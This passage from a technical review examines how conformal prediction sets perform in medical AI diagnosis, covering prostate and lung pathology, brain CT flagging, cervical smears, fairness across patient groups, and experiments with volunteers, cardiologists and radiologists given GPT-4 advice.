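Results were much worse when the AI graded the cancers on the five-step scale of the International Society of Urological Pathology. On its own, the AI disagreed with Egevad's grade for 117 of the 354 cancers (33%). Olsson and colleagues chose a confidence level of 67% because specialists had defined a consensus grade as one that two-thirds of a panel agree on. But how often pathologists agree doesn't determine how many wrong grades a hospital should accept.

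The table shows the results for the 354 cancers. Its last column assumes that every non-empty set without the true grade was a singleton:

| Confidence level | Correct singletons | Non-empty sets without the true grade | Several grades, including the true one | Empty sets | Highest possible share of wrong singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 174 | 98 | 72 | 10 | 36% |
| 80% | 132 | 62 | 153 | 7 | 32% |
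| 85% for grade 1, 67% for the rest | 168 | 70 | 110 | 6 | 29% |

At 67% confidence, the rule would have accepted up to 272 grades, and up to 98 of them (36%) would have been wrong. If 20 of those 98 sets had contained several grades, the rule would have referred them instead, and 31% of the accepted grades would have been wrong. The rule would have sent at least 82 biopsies to a pathologist, but the accepted grades would have been little or no more reliable than the AI's unfiltered answers. At 80% confidence, the rule would have referred at least 45% of the biopsies, and almost a third of the accepted grades could still have been wrong.

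Class-wise calibration increased errors for grade 1, the mildest and most common grade. The AI alone misgraded about 15% of these cancers, but with class-wise calibration at 67% confidence, 28% got a non-empty set that left out grade 1. That confidence level allows an error rate of 33%, so the method could drop the right grade even when it was the AI's first choice. Raising the confidence level for grade 1 to 85% reduced these misses from 49 to 20.

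Some of the errors may reflect disagreement between pathologists. Olsson and colleagues also tested the AI on 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently. The AI's prediction sets contained 65% of the specialists' individual grades at 67% confidence and 83% at 80% confidence. Sets with more than one grade typically had two. The sets may be useful for showing a doctor the range of expert opinion, even though those with a single grade are not safe to accept.

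Telling two types of lung cancer apart falls between these tasks in difficulty. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma on digital tissue slides. It combines conformal prediction with two additions to the classifier. One measures how far an image is from the training data, and the other discards parts of the slide that don't help tell the cancers apart. The main data were 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection.

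With a coverage target of 95%, TRUECAM reduced the number of wrongly classified patients from 14 to fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. The original network was 84.3% accurate, so its 14 errors imply a test group of roughly 90 patients. On that basis, the rule would have referred about 17% of them, and about 5% of the accepted labels would have been wrong. Part of the improvement came from the two additions, which had raised accuracy to about 90% before any patients were referred and would have left about nine errors.

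Zhang and colleagues also report the singleton error rate, which few papers do. For a version without the slide filter, it fell from about 12.5% with no referrals to 1.9% with a 99% coverage target. That is about one error in 50 accepted labels, although they describe it as one per 100 patients. This version gave about six more patients a correct singleton than a rival method did, an increase of 23.4%. Those figures imply only about 32 correct singletons in total, with roughly two-thirds of the patients referred to a pathologist.

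A more accurate classifier abstains less often. Two general-purpose pathology models, UNI and CONCH, classified about 93% and 92% of patients correctly on their own and needed fewer abstentions to reach the same coverage. The research has since appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) says the team has extended TRUECAM to breast, brain and kidney cancer and to a task with 46 cancer classes.

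With a weak classifier, the rule has almost nothing to accept. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, the study in which 79.7% of misclassified cases still had the true label in the set, used tissue images and gene activity from American patients with breast or lung cancer. These are its average results at a 90% coverage target:

| Task | Accuracy of the top answer | Coverage | Average number of labels | Singletons | Wrong top answers with the true label in the set |
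|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: loss of heterozygosity (a genetic marker) | 59.6% | 90.2% | 1.99 | 23.6% | 75.7% |
| Breast: cancer subtype | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.00 | 31.0% | 72.6% |
| Lung: biopsy site | 45.6% | 93.1% | 2.55 | 1.4% | 87.3% |
| Lung: tumour site | 44.4% | 91.5% | 2.51 | 3.3% | 84.8% |

The paper calls the last column the rescue rate and describes it as evidence of a meaningful safety net. But it follows almost entirely from the accuracy and the coverage. If a set always includes the model's top answer, then:

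coverage = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × rescue rate

For the breast cancer subtypes, this gives 0.641 + 0.359 × 0.726 = 0.902, which is the reported coverage. The same calculation matches the reported coverage in the other three rows. At a given coverage, a less accurate model therefore has a higher rescue rate, and the highest rates in the table are for the tasks where the top answer was usually wrong.

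The accept-or-refer rule would have referred between 69% and 99% of these patients, and the labels it accepted could still have been unreliable. For the breast cancer subtypes, the sets missed the true label in 9.8% of cases. If each of those sets contained only one label, almost a third of the accepted labels would have been wrong.

### Images unlike the training data

In all the results so far, the test cases resembled the calibration cases. Olsson and colleagues tested the effect of a new scanner using 449 slides digitised on two scanners. They trained the AI on images from one scanner and tested it on images from the other. At every error level they chose, the prediction sets omitted the true label more often than that level allowed. Coverage on the same slides was valid when the training and test images came from the same scanner, so the change of scanner must have caused the failure.

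Error rates also differed from their targets on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway, where the laboratory and scanner were different. Benign biopsies made up 33% of the Karolinska set and 71% of the Stavanger set, compared with 56% of the calibration set, so the mix of patients may have affected the error rates as well as the equipment.

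Olsson and colleagues argue that hospitals can detect such failures quickly. They compared predictions for the calibration cases with predictions for new ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples are likely to come from the same distribution. They drew random samples of increasing size to estimate how many biopsies the test needs to detect a difference. The test needed 49 for the new scanner, 12 for Stavanger and 10 for Karolinska.

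These are small numbers for a busy laboratory, which could run the check before relying on the AI. The test only detects a change, so someone must still recalibrate the system with labelled local cases. At the 5% significance level used, one check in 20 would give a false alarm when nothing had changed, so a hospital that tested every new batch would need a stricter level. A shift that affects only a few patients, such as those with a rare condition, may not change the overall distribution enough for the test to detect it.

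In a separate test, Olsson and colleagues collected 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including benign conditions that resemble cancer and rare types of prostate cancer. The AI alone was wrong about 44 of them (25%). With conformal prediction at 99.9% confidence, 143 biopsies (80%) got both labels and only three got a single label that was wrong. Referral to a clinician would have prevented many of the AI's errors.

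However, the remaining singletons were much less reliable than those in the main test. Three of the 36 (8.3%) were wrong, compared with 0.16% for ordinary biopsies. In two of the errors, the AI labelled Cowper's glands, which are normal structures, as cancer. In the third, it labelled a cancer as benign. None of the benign look-alikes got a correct singleton. No case got an empty set, although the paper describes an empty set as the typical sign of a case very different from the training data.

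Coverage can fall much further when images don't belong to any of the possible classes. Zhang and colleagues mixed lung cancer slides with slides from an equal number of patients with other cancers, mostly of the bladder, which can look similar under a microscope. Without a check for slides of other cancers, coverage fell to 47.8%, against a target of 95%. Coverage of about 47.5%, half the target, was expected because neither lung cancer label is correct for the other cancers, so no prediction set for those slides could contain the right answer.

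TRUECAM screens for foreign slides before classification by scoring how unusual each slide is. With a cut-off at which 95% of the rejected slides were foreign, it caught 92.9% of the foreign slides. Catching 99% meant also rejecting 39% of the genuine lung cancer slides, all of which would need a pathologist. To avoid such a strict cut-off, Zhang and colleagues let some foreign slides through and enlarge the prediction sets to compensate. Overall coverage then stayed close to 95% as the proportion of foreign slides varied. However, there were more abstentions on genuine cases, and the foreign slides that got through still could not receive a correct label.

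Conformal prediction alone does not reliably flag unsuitable images. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) tested three networks that classify small sections of cervical smear images. When they added increasing amounts of visual noise, the prediction sets grew for only one network. When they replaced the smears with images of bone marrow, the sets grew only for a different network. The response seems to depend on how each network processes images, so a hospital could not assume that a meaningless image would produce a large set and go to a clinician.

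Recalibrating on local patients can restore performance after a gradual change. AuntMinnie's *Locally derived calibration sets prove useful for predicting AI performance* reports that this worked for conformal triage of head CT scans from patients seen several years after the model was trained. With target predictive values of 85% and 95%, the method abstained on only 7% of cases.

### Flagging difficult brain scans

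*Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Gamble, Faghani and Erickson, 2024) reports the most impressive figures for flagging difficult cases. The study used 491 head CT scans from New Delhi, in which three senior radiologists had looked for five types of bleeding. Slices were "definite" if all three agreed and "challenging" if they did not. The researchers trained and calibrated the model on definite slices only, calibrating each class separately. The system flagged a slice if a prediction set included both the presence and the absence of one type of bleeding, or more than one type at the same spot. It flagged 6,837 of the 6,856 challenging slices (99.7%) and none of the 1,545 definite test slices.

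The flags identified slices on which the model performed badly. It found 92.7% of the haemorrhages on the definite slices but only 14.5% on the challenging ones. It still missed 153 of the 2,105 haemorrhages on the definite slices and produced 187 false positives there. The system flagged none of these slices, so the accept-or-refer rule would have accepted all of those errors. The flags separated cases on which radiologists disagreed from cases on which they agreed, which is different from separating the model's errors from its correct answers.

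There are other reasons to doubt the 99.7% figure. Gamble and colleagues tried 441 combinations of two thresholds and chose the best using the same definite test slices. Choosing the conformal threshold this way loses the usual coverage guarantee and makes the results look better than they would on new slices. Some scans also belonged to both groups, because radiologists could agree about one type of bleeding and disagree about another. A flag applies to a whole slice, so it is hard to see how the two groups could separate so cleanly.

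The flagging test also left out scans on which all three radiologists saw no bleeding, although such scans are common in practice. When Gamble and colleagues ran the model on them separately, it raised a false alarm on about a quarter of 82,321 slices. On a second dataset, from hospitals in the United States and Brazil, the share of bleeding it detected fell to 70.3%, and it correctly cleared 68.0% of the slices without bleeding. Gamble and colleagues do not report how many slices the system flagged in either case, so it is unclear whether referral would have caught these errors. The abstract of the journal version, *Applying Conformal Prediction to a Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2024), reports the 99.7% figure but not the weaker results.

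### Which diagnoses are in the set

The coverage guarantee concerns only the true label, so a prediction set can also include implausible diagnoses. A clinician who receives a referred case with its prediction set may assume that every label in it is plausible.

Hagos and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing prediction sets with the opinions of four experts. Their data came from 301 cervical smears taken at a hospital in rural Kenya. The test set had 438 tiles from 25 slides, and each expert had given every tile one label: no lesion, a low-grade lesion, a high-grade lesion or an artefact. The expert set for a tile contained each different label it received, so it had two labels if the experts were split between two. They combined three networks with three conformal methods and tried error levels from 5% to 20%.

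On average, the prediction set matched the experts' set exactly for only 33% of the tiles. At an error level of 5%, between 63% and 82% of the labels in an average prediction set had been chosen by at least one of the four experts, depending on the network and method. The sets included 68% to 79% of the labels the experts had chosen.

An exact match is a demanding test, since the networks were trained on one label per tile and conformal prediction isn't designed to reproduce a range of opinions. The experts agreed only moderately with each other. However, the tiles were easier than those in practice, because an AI had selected the ones it was most confident about and the researchers had dropped tiles on which no two experts agreed. Ordinary coverage also fell short of the 95% target with the basic score, at 89% to 93% for the three networks. The other two methods reached 94% to 98%, but with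 larger sets.

The sets were better at showing how ambiguous a tile was than at showing which labels were in doubt. The best combination produced a set with the same number of labels as the experts' set for 93% of the tiles, but exactly the same labels for only 29%. The worst combination matched the number for 58%. These results are more encouraging for the accept-or-refer rule, which uses only the number of labels, than for a clinician who has to choose between the labels.

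The labels can also mislead when the true diagnosis is missing from the set. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* gives the example of a dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, for which the set contained two skin cancers and a precancerous condition. Because the set had three labels, the case would have gone to a clinician, but all three diagnoses were wrong and more serious than the true one.

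That study mainly compares patient groups. It used 23,254 images from ISIC 2019, a collection of images from mostly white patients, and 12,209 from a hospital in South Korea. The coverage target was 80%. Depending on the diagnosis, the true label was among the two most probable labels in the set for 80% to 100% of the ISIC images and about 70% to 90% of the Korean images. Most sets for the ISIC images had one or two labels, while most sets for the Korean images had several.

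An accept-or-refer rule would therefore probably have given Korean patients fewer immediate answers and clinicians more work. Something other than ethnicity may explain this, because the researchers trained and calibrated a separate model for each collection, and the Korean model covered 12 diagnoses instead of eight. Its top answer was right almost as often (68.8% of the time, compared with 70.3%), which suggests that the longer list of diagnoses accounts for at least some of the difference in set size.

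A clearer comparison would apply one model and one calibration set to both groups and measure coverage in each, to show what happens if a hospital calibrates on mostly white patients and then uses the threshold for everyone. The TRUECAM experiments come closer to this because they compare racial groups within the same collection. At 90% coverage, TRUECAM's additions to the classifier reduced the largest gap in average set size between the groups by 42% in one collection and 27% in another. A smaller gap makes referrals more even, but it doesn't show whether the accepted labels are equally accurate for each group.

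### The clinician in the calculation

A test on stored data that counts only the AI's errors assumes, in effect, that the clinician will reach the recorded diagnosis in every referred case. Olsson and colleagues make this assumption explicitly in one calculation, where they assign an expert's accuracy to the biopsies the AI was uncertain about. The combined system then scores 99.9% on a standard measure of how well it separates cancer from benign tissue, compared with 99.7% for the AI alone.

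The assumption matters more when the rule refers more cases. In the main prostate test, the rule reduced the AI's errors from 14 to one by referring 175 biopsies to pathologists. If the pathologists were wrong about more than 13 of those 175 (7.4%), the combination would make more errors than the AI alone. At the 2% error rate reported for pathologists, they would make three or four errors, bringing the total to four or five. But that rate is for biopsies in general, and the referred ones may be harder.

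For the unusual tissue, the rule referred 143 biopsies and prevented 41 errors, so pathologists could be wrong about 29% of the referred cases before the advantage disappeared. That leaves more room for error, but pathologists also typically find these tissue types difficult. For grading, it is unclear what counts as a correct answer, because the reference was one pathologist's opinion and others often disagree.

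Stored data also cannot show how clinicians respond to the system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test TRUECAM with pathologists, who might override a correct single-label prediction or accept a wrong one, and that its effect on patients is unknown. Referral changes the mix of cases a pathologist sees. Cancers made up 45% of the biopsies in the main prostate test but only 29% of the referred ones, and nobody has measured whether pathologists would read these as carefully as they would the full set.

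## Experiments with people who are not clinicians

A prediction set can contain the right answer and still not help, because the person reading it may choose a different answer. In most experiments on how people use prediction sets, volunteers recruited online label everyday photographs, texts or recordings. The first comparison in the D-CP study had only 15 people in each group, enough to detect only a large difference in accuracy. Later experiments had hundreds or thousands of participants.

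### Prediction sets and lists of fixed length

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomized trial with 450 people and registered their main comparisons in advance. Each person did one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs taken from awkward angles (20 possible labels), identifying the emotion in an online comment (10 labels) or classifying a highlighted name in a sentence from Wikipedia (20 labels). For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels and 50 saw a prediction set. Everyone could choose any label.

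The researchers measured how often the three-label lists contained the right answer, then chose the error level so that the prediction sets would contain it equally often. On the test items, the sets contained it slightly less often (91.8% against 94.4% for emotions), so any advantage they had could not come from including it more often. The sets were also shorter on average, and their length varied with the model's uncertainty. The trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

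The table gives the effects on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation between participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Accuracy of the model alone | Average labels per set | Three labels against no help | Sets against no help | Sets against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
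| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these effects were statistically significant except the effect of 0.3 for photographs. On the emotion task, people given sets were 3.7 percentage points more accurate than people given three labels (59.1% against 55.4%). But people with sets were less accurate than the model alone on emotions and names. On photographs, all three groups were more accurate than the model, even though they saw each photograph for only 0.22 seconds.

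The effect of prediction sets on speed varied by task. They made people much faster on the name task (d = 0.9 against either alternative). On the photograph task, the difference from no help was smaller and not significant, and on the emotion task, people without help were fastest on average.

In an unplanned analysis by Cresswell and colleagues, the sets improved accuracy most when they contained one label. Under the accept-or-refer rule, clinicians never receive cases with one-label sets, so the average gain in the trial probably overstates how much the sets would help them.

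The researchers repeated the emotion task with 50 new people and longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the original sets. For sets of the same size, people did about equally well in both versions, but the longer version produced fewer sets with only one label. A difference of 2.2 points between groups of 50 could easily be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that shorter sets are better.

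### Easy, hard and degraded images

With many more possible labels, prediction sets can be too long to read quickly. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, recruited 600 people to label photographs using 1,000 categories. One group had no help. Each of the other groups saw either the model's top label, its top ten labels or a prediction set with a 95% coverage target. The first two displays included the model's softmax values, while the prediction sets only listed the labels in order of probability. Participants could also search all the categories for a better label.

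Each person labelled 16 images. The researchers had degraded 12 of them with blur, snow or frost to represent images unlike the calibration data. Half the images were "easy", which in effect meant the model gave the true label a probability of at least about 49%, and the rest were "hard". Within each group, half the images had relatively short prediction sets and half had long ones.

| Images | Average labels per set | Accuracy with one label | Accuracy with ten labels | Accuracy with a set |
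|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Degraded, easy | 16.6 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Degraded, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Degraded, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets helped most on hard images. On clear, hard images with longer sets, averaging 51.5 labels, accuracy with a set fell to 52.8%. The figures for clear images are imprecise because each participant saw only one image of each kind, and the uncertainty ranges for sets and ten-label lists overlap.

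The sets compare less favourably with no help. On degraded, hard images with shorter sets, people without help were right 23.6% of the time, and the sets nearly doubled their accuracy. On degraded, hard images with longer sets, people without help were right 52.2% of the time, about as often as people shown sets and more often than people shown one or ten labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases.

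Sets did worst on the easy images because of how the researchers defined "easy". The model's top label was right for every easy image in the experiment, so people who saw only that label could get a perfect score by accepting it. People who saw a set also had wrong labels to choose from. They often missed the right label even when the set contained it. On clear images, 60% of the wrong answers were given when the right label was in the set.

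Over all 16 images, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with sets. The small lead for sets depends on the mix of images. Among the degraded images, accuracy with sets was about 10 points lower than with a single label on easy images and about 19 points higher on hard ones. Half the images were easy, and a single label would have been better overall if more than about two-thirds had been. Easy images would be far more common in ordinary use, since the model's top label was right for 82.5% of clear photographs.

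Participants took about 20 minutes on average, and those shown ten labels or sets took slightly longer than the rest. Participants did not seem to notice which display helped more. Those shown sets said they would pay $1.78 to use them again, although the sets had raised their average bonus by only $0.98. The other two groups overvalued their displays by similar amounts.

The degraded images were a mild test of distribution shift, because the sets still contained the true label for 90% of the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found coverage of around 80% with other selections of degraded images. The experiment shows how people use sets that have grown longer but usually still contain the true label. It did not test a collapse in coverage like the one in the lung cancer tests with slides of other cancers.

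### Permission to leave the set

In the trial with three-label lists, people chose a label from their prediction set at a rate close to the stated coverage. On photographs, for example, they did so 95% of the time when the stated coverage was 94%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of the sets may help people judge when to trust them. But someone who rejected 5% of the sets at random would also match the overall rate, so matching it doesn't require that judgement.

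In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people benefit from being able to choose a label outside the prediction set. They asked 2,751 people to sort photographs with added visual noise into 16 categories, and collected 194,407 answers across 1,200 photographs. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. In the restricted version, participants had to choose a label from the prediction set. In the free version, they could also select "Other" and then any label outside the set. If a set was empty, both versions allowed any label.

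People were more accurate in the restricted version at every error level where the system performed well. The paper presents the difference as two curves, without a single effect size. To explain the difference, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared answers in the free version and found that people always gave fewer right answers when the set omitted the true label than wrong answers when the set contained it. But some of those wrong answers came from people who picked a wrong label from the set, which the restriction would not have prevented. The counts therefore don't show how often people chose a label outside a set that contained the true one.

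The result is also compatible with people sometimes knowing when a set is wrong. With 95% coverage, the set omits the correct answer in five cases out of 100, and choosing an answer outside it can help only in those five. Suppose someone recognises three of them and answers correctly. That gain disappears if the same person also answers outside the set in three of the other 95 cases that they would otherwise have got right. Being allowed to answer outside a high-coverage set therefore helps only people who very rarely do so when the set contains the correct answer.

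The restricted version still needs a good error level, and the researchers searched for one by observing people's answers instead of simulating them. To speed up the search, they assumed counterfactual monotonicity, which means that a person who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. Someone who correctly picks melanoma from {mole, melanoma, keratosis}, for example, would also have picked it from {mole, melanoma}. It follows that a person who misses the right label in a set would also have missed it in any larger set.

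With this assumption, the researchers can learn about many error levels from one answer. After a right answer, they can infer the result at every higher error level, because the person would have been right with each smaller set that kept the true label and wrong with each one that dropped it. They had 120 calibration images, which gave 120 possible thresholds. An ordinary search needs 120 answers to try each threshold once, whereas a search that halves the remaining range each time needs about seven.

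Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person can see an image for the first time only once. The average results were consistent with it. People were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true label, except on images so easy that they were almost always right. Even when the researchers shuffled the results for all images to break this pattern, the search found an error level that gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible. The assumption could still fail in medicine, for example if an extra diagnosis on the list reminded a doctor to check for a sign that ruled out the others.

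*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), extends restricted choice to a series of decisions. 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game in which they tried to stop a wildfire spreading across a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, they chose one burning tile to extinguish. The AI scored every burning tile, and players could choose only from those whose scores were close enough to the best. The sets of allowed tiles were not conformal and had no coverage guarantee.

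With the best setting, players' results were about 30% better than without help and 2.3% better than the AI's own, so the AI accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers chose the best setting by comparing many on the same games, which may have exaggerated the small margin over the AI. The experiment had no group that could choose tiles outside the set, so it cannot show whether the restriction itself helped.

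### Unequal benefits

Prediction sets can help people more with some groups of cases than with others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 600 people and three new tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photograph, identifying it from a short biography, and recognising emotions in recorded speech. For each task, 50 people had no help and three groups of 50 saw sets with a coverage target of 90%. The first group's sets used one threshold for all cases, the second's used a separate threshold for each age group or gender, and the third's came from a non-conformal method that fixes the average number of labels.

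Separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefits less equal. The last column compares how much the sets improved the odds of a right answer for the group they helped most and the group they helped least, so 1 means equal benefit:

| Task and groups | Thresholds | Largest gap in coverage (points) | Largest gap in average set size (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Shared | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
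| Photographs, by age | Separate | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Shared | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, by gender | Separate | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Speech, by gender | Shared | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Speech, by gender | Separate | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Raising coverage for a group that is difficult for the model means adding labels to that group's prediction sets, and longer sets help people less. With a separate threshold for each group, the odds of a right answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people. The fall was not statistically significant, and neither were several other single-group results. The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern, which was the same in all three tasks.

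Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage, but their data include an exception. With the non-conformal method, the average set size for biographies of men and women differed by only 0.01 labels, yet the ratio of benefits was 1.34, slightly worse than with separate thresholds. Equal set sizes can also leave one group of patients with lower coverage. Under the accept-or-refer rule, longer sets would at least send more of those patients to a clinician.

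The non-conformal sets improved accuracy about as much as the conformal sets with a shared threshold. People seem to benefit from a short list whose length varies, whether or not it has a coverage guarantee. The guarantee may still matter to a hospital that has to choose an error level.

### Why the results differ

In the two trials that compared sets with lists of fixed length, sets helped most when the model was certain in one and did best on hard images in the other, partly because they were compared with different alternatives. On an easy case, a set with one label is better than a list of three, two of which must be wrong, but a set of several labels is worse than a single correct label. On a hard case, a single label is often wrong, while a longer set usually still contains the answer.

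The trials also treated probabilities differently. Cresswell and colleagues removed the model's probabilities and the order of its labels from both kinds of list. They therefore showed that sets are better than lists without probabilities, but did not test whether sets are better than lists that include them. Zhang and colleagues included softmax values in the top-ten list, and on easy degraded images this list did better than sets that averaged only five labels. They suspect that the values made the right label easier to find.

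The choice of test items also affects how far the results generalise. Cresswell and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same source as the calibration items, so the intended coverage applied to what participants saw. Zhang and colleagues chose 80 images to fill categories of difficulty and set size. Their results are useful for comparing the displays within a category, but their overall averages do not predict performance on a natural mix of images. The D-CP experiment used a favourable choice of images, so its results are even harder to generalise.

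None of these experiments shows that people understand a long set as a sign of uncertainty. People took longer over items with larger sets, but people who saw no sets also took longer over those items, so the items were probably harder. In the study with 1,000 categories, 48% of people given sets always answered from them when images were degraded, compared with 25% of people given ten-label lists. Those given sets may have recognised that the sets were more reliable, or a set of 90 labels may have included whatever answer they had in mind.

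The wording on the screen could also have affected how much people trusted the sets. In the emotion task, participants read that there was a 92% probability that the answer was one of the labels shown. This is the common misreading of coverage as a probability for a single case, and it would mislead people most on hard cases, where coverage can be lower.

### Differences between volunteers and clinicians

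The volunteers had only the photograph, text or recording that was given to the model. Hullman and colleagues point out that people limited to the same information as a statistical model have tended to do worse than the model ever since psychologists began making the comparison in the 1950s. It is therefore unsurprising that the model alone did better than people with sets on two of the three tasks in the first trial. Clinicians often have information about a patient that the model lacks. This could make them much better than volunteers at recognising that a set is wrong, so the finding in favour of restricted choice is one of the least likely to carry over to clinicians.

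Some findings should carry over better to clinicians, who also have to compare every label on a list and can miss the right answer in a long one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that smaller sets were easier to use for both the more accurate and the less accurate half of their participants. But the gap between those halves is small compared with the gap between a volunteer and a specialist. Most adults are also experienced at recognising chairs and dogs, so these tasks don't show what happens when someone with little experience of a disease sees its name on a list.

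Participants in these experiments had unusually good conditions for learning. In both trials by Cresswell and colleagues, they did 20 practice items and saw the right answer after every response, so they could find out within minutes how often the sets were wrong. Clinicians rarely get such quick feedback. In the first trial, every label was also equally common, so participants had no rare category to overlook.

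All the labelling experiments counted every error equally. Hullman and colleagues consider accuracy a poor measure of a decision when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose prediction sets lead doctors to clear six more harmless moles out of 100 lesions but also to miss two more melanomas. Accuracy rises by four percentage points, but if a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed melanoma as 10, the sets prevent 6 units and cause 20. Zhang and colleagues did measure how far each wrong label was from the right one in a tree of categories, so mistaking one breed of dog for another counted as a smaller error than mistaking a dog for a truck. That distance may not reflect harm in medicine, where two conditions can look almost the same and need completely different treatment.

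## Experiments and interviews with clinicians

Few experiments have given clinicians several possible diagnoses instead of one. The experiment closest to a test of prediction sets involved cardiologists, but the researchers simulated the AI. Two others, one with radiologists and one with both spine surgeons and radiologists, presented competing diagnoses without using conformal prediction.

### Sets for cardiologists

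Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Different heart conditions can produce overlapping signs, so the researchers argue that a set of possible conditions may suit the task better than the single answer most AI systems give. One group of cardiologists received a single answer as advice, and the other received a set. The researchers also tested the effect of adding written explanations of the advice.

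Cardiologists who received prediction sets were significantly more accurate. The advantage was clearest in complex cases (Cohen's d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). Explanations relevant to the case improved accuracy further (d = 0.62).

As in the trial with volunteers, d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If the cardiologists' scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a d of 0.53 would mean a difference of about six points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen cardiologist with sets would do better on complex cases than a randomly chosen one from the other group about 65% of the time. Among the less experienced cardiologists, the figure would be 68%.

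These are medium-sized effects, but 62 people are too few to measure them precisely. If each group had 31 members and the comparison was between their average scores, the 95% confidence interval for complex cases would run from about 0.02, which is almost no effect, to 1.04, which is a very large one. The figure for less experienced cardiologists is even less certain because it comes from only part of the sample.

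The experiment used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which researchers secretly play the part of the machine. This lets them test a way of presenting advice before the system exists, but it doesn't show whether a working conformal predictor would produce equally helpful sets. The cervical smear study by Hagos and colleagues found that real prediction sets often include unlikely labels, and some omit the true one. A hospital would also need to know how cardiologists respond when the sets become much longer after a change of equipment.

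The result for complex cases is encouraging for the accept-or-refer rule, which is meant to send these cases to clinicians. It also agrees with the experiment in which volunteers chose from 1,000 categories and sets helped most on hard images. However, the cardiologists' results compare sets with single labels, so they cannot show whether a hospital should give clinicians sets or no advice on referred cases.

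### Five diagnoses from a language model

A larger experiment found no clear benefit from showing doctors a list. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, making 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, which normally offers multiple-choice answers, but the radiologists had to write their own.

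The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group received no AI advice, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format. The first format gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The third, known as chain-of-thought, gave one diagnosis and explained step by step how the evidence led to it.

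| Advice | Radiologists | Accuracy of the AI's advice | Gain over no advice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
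| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The last two columns show how often the radiologist's answer matched the AI's diagnosis, or the first one if the AI gave a list. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. Radiologists given lists were more than twice as likely as the other radiologists to give the AI's wrong diagnosis.

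One of the patients was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass behind the eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in the body. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. GPT-4's list started with metastatic carcinoma, followed by orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis, and did not include melanoma. The step-by-step version gave the correct diagnosis, eye melanoma that had spread.

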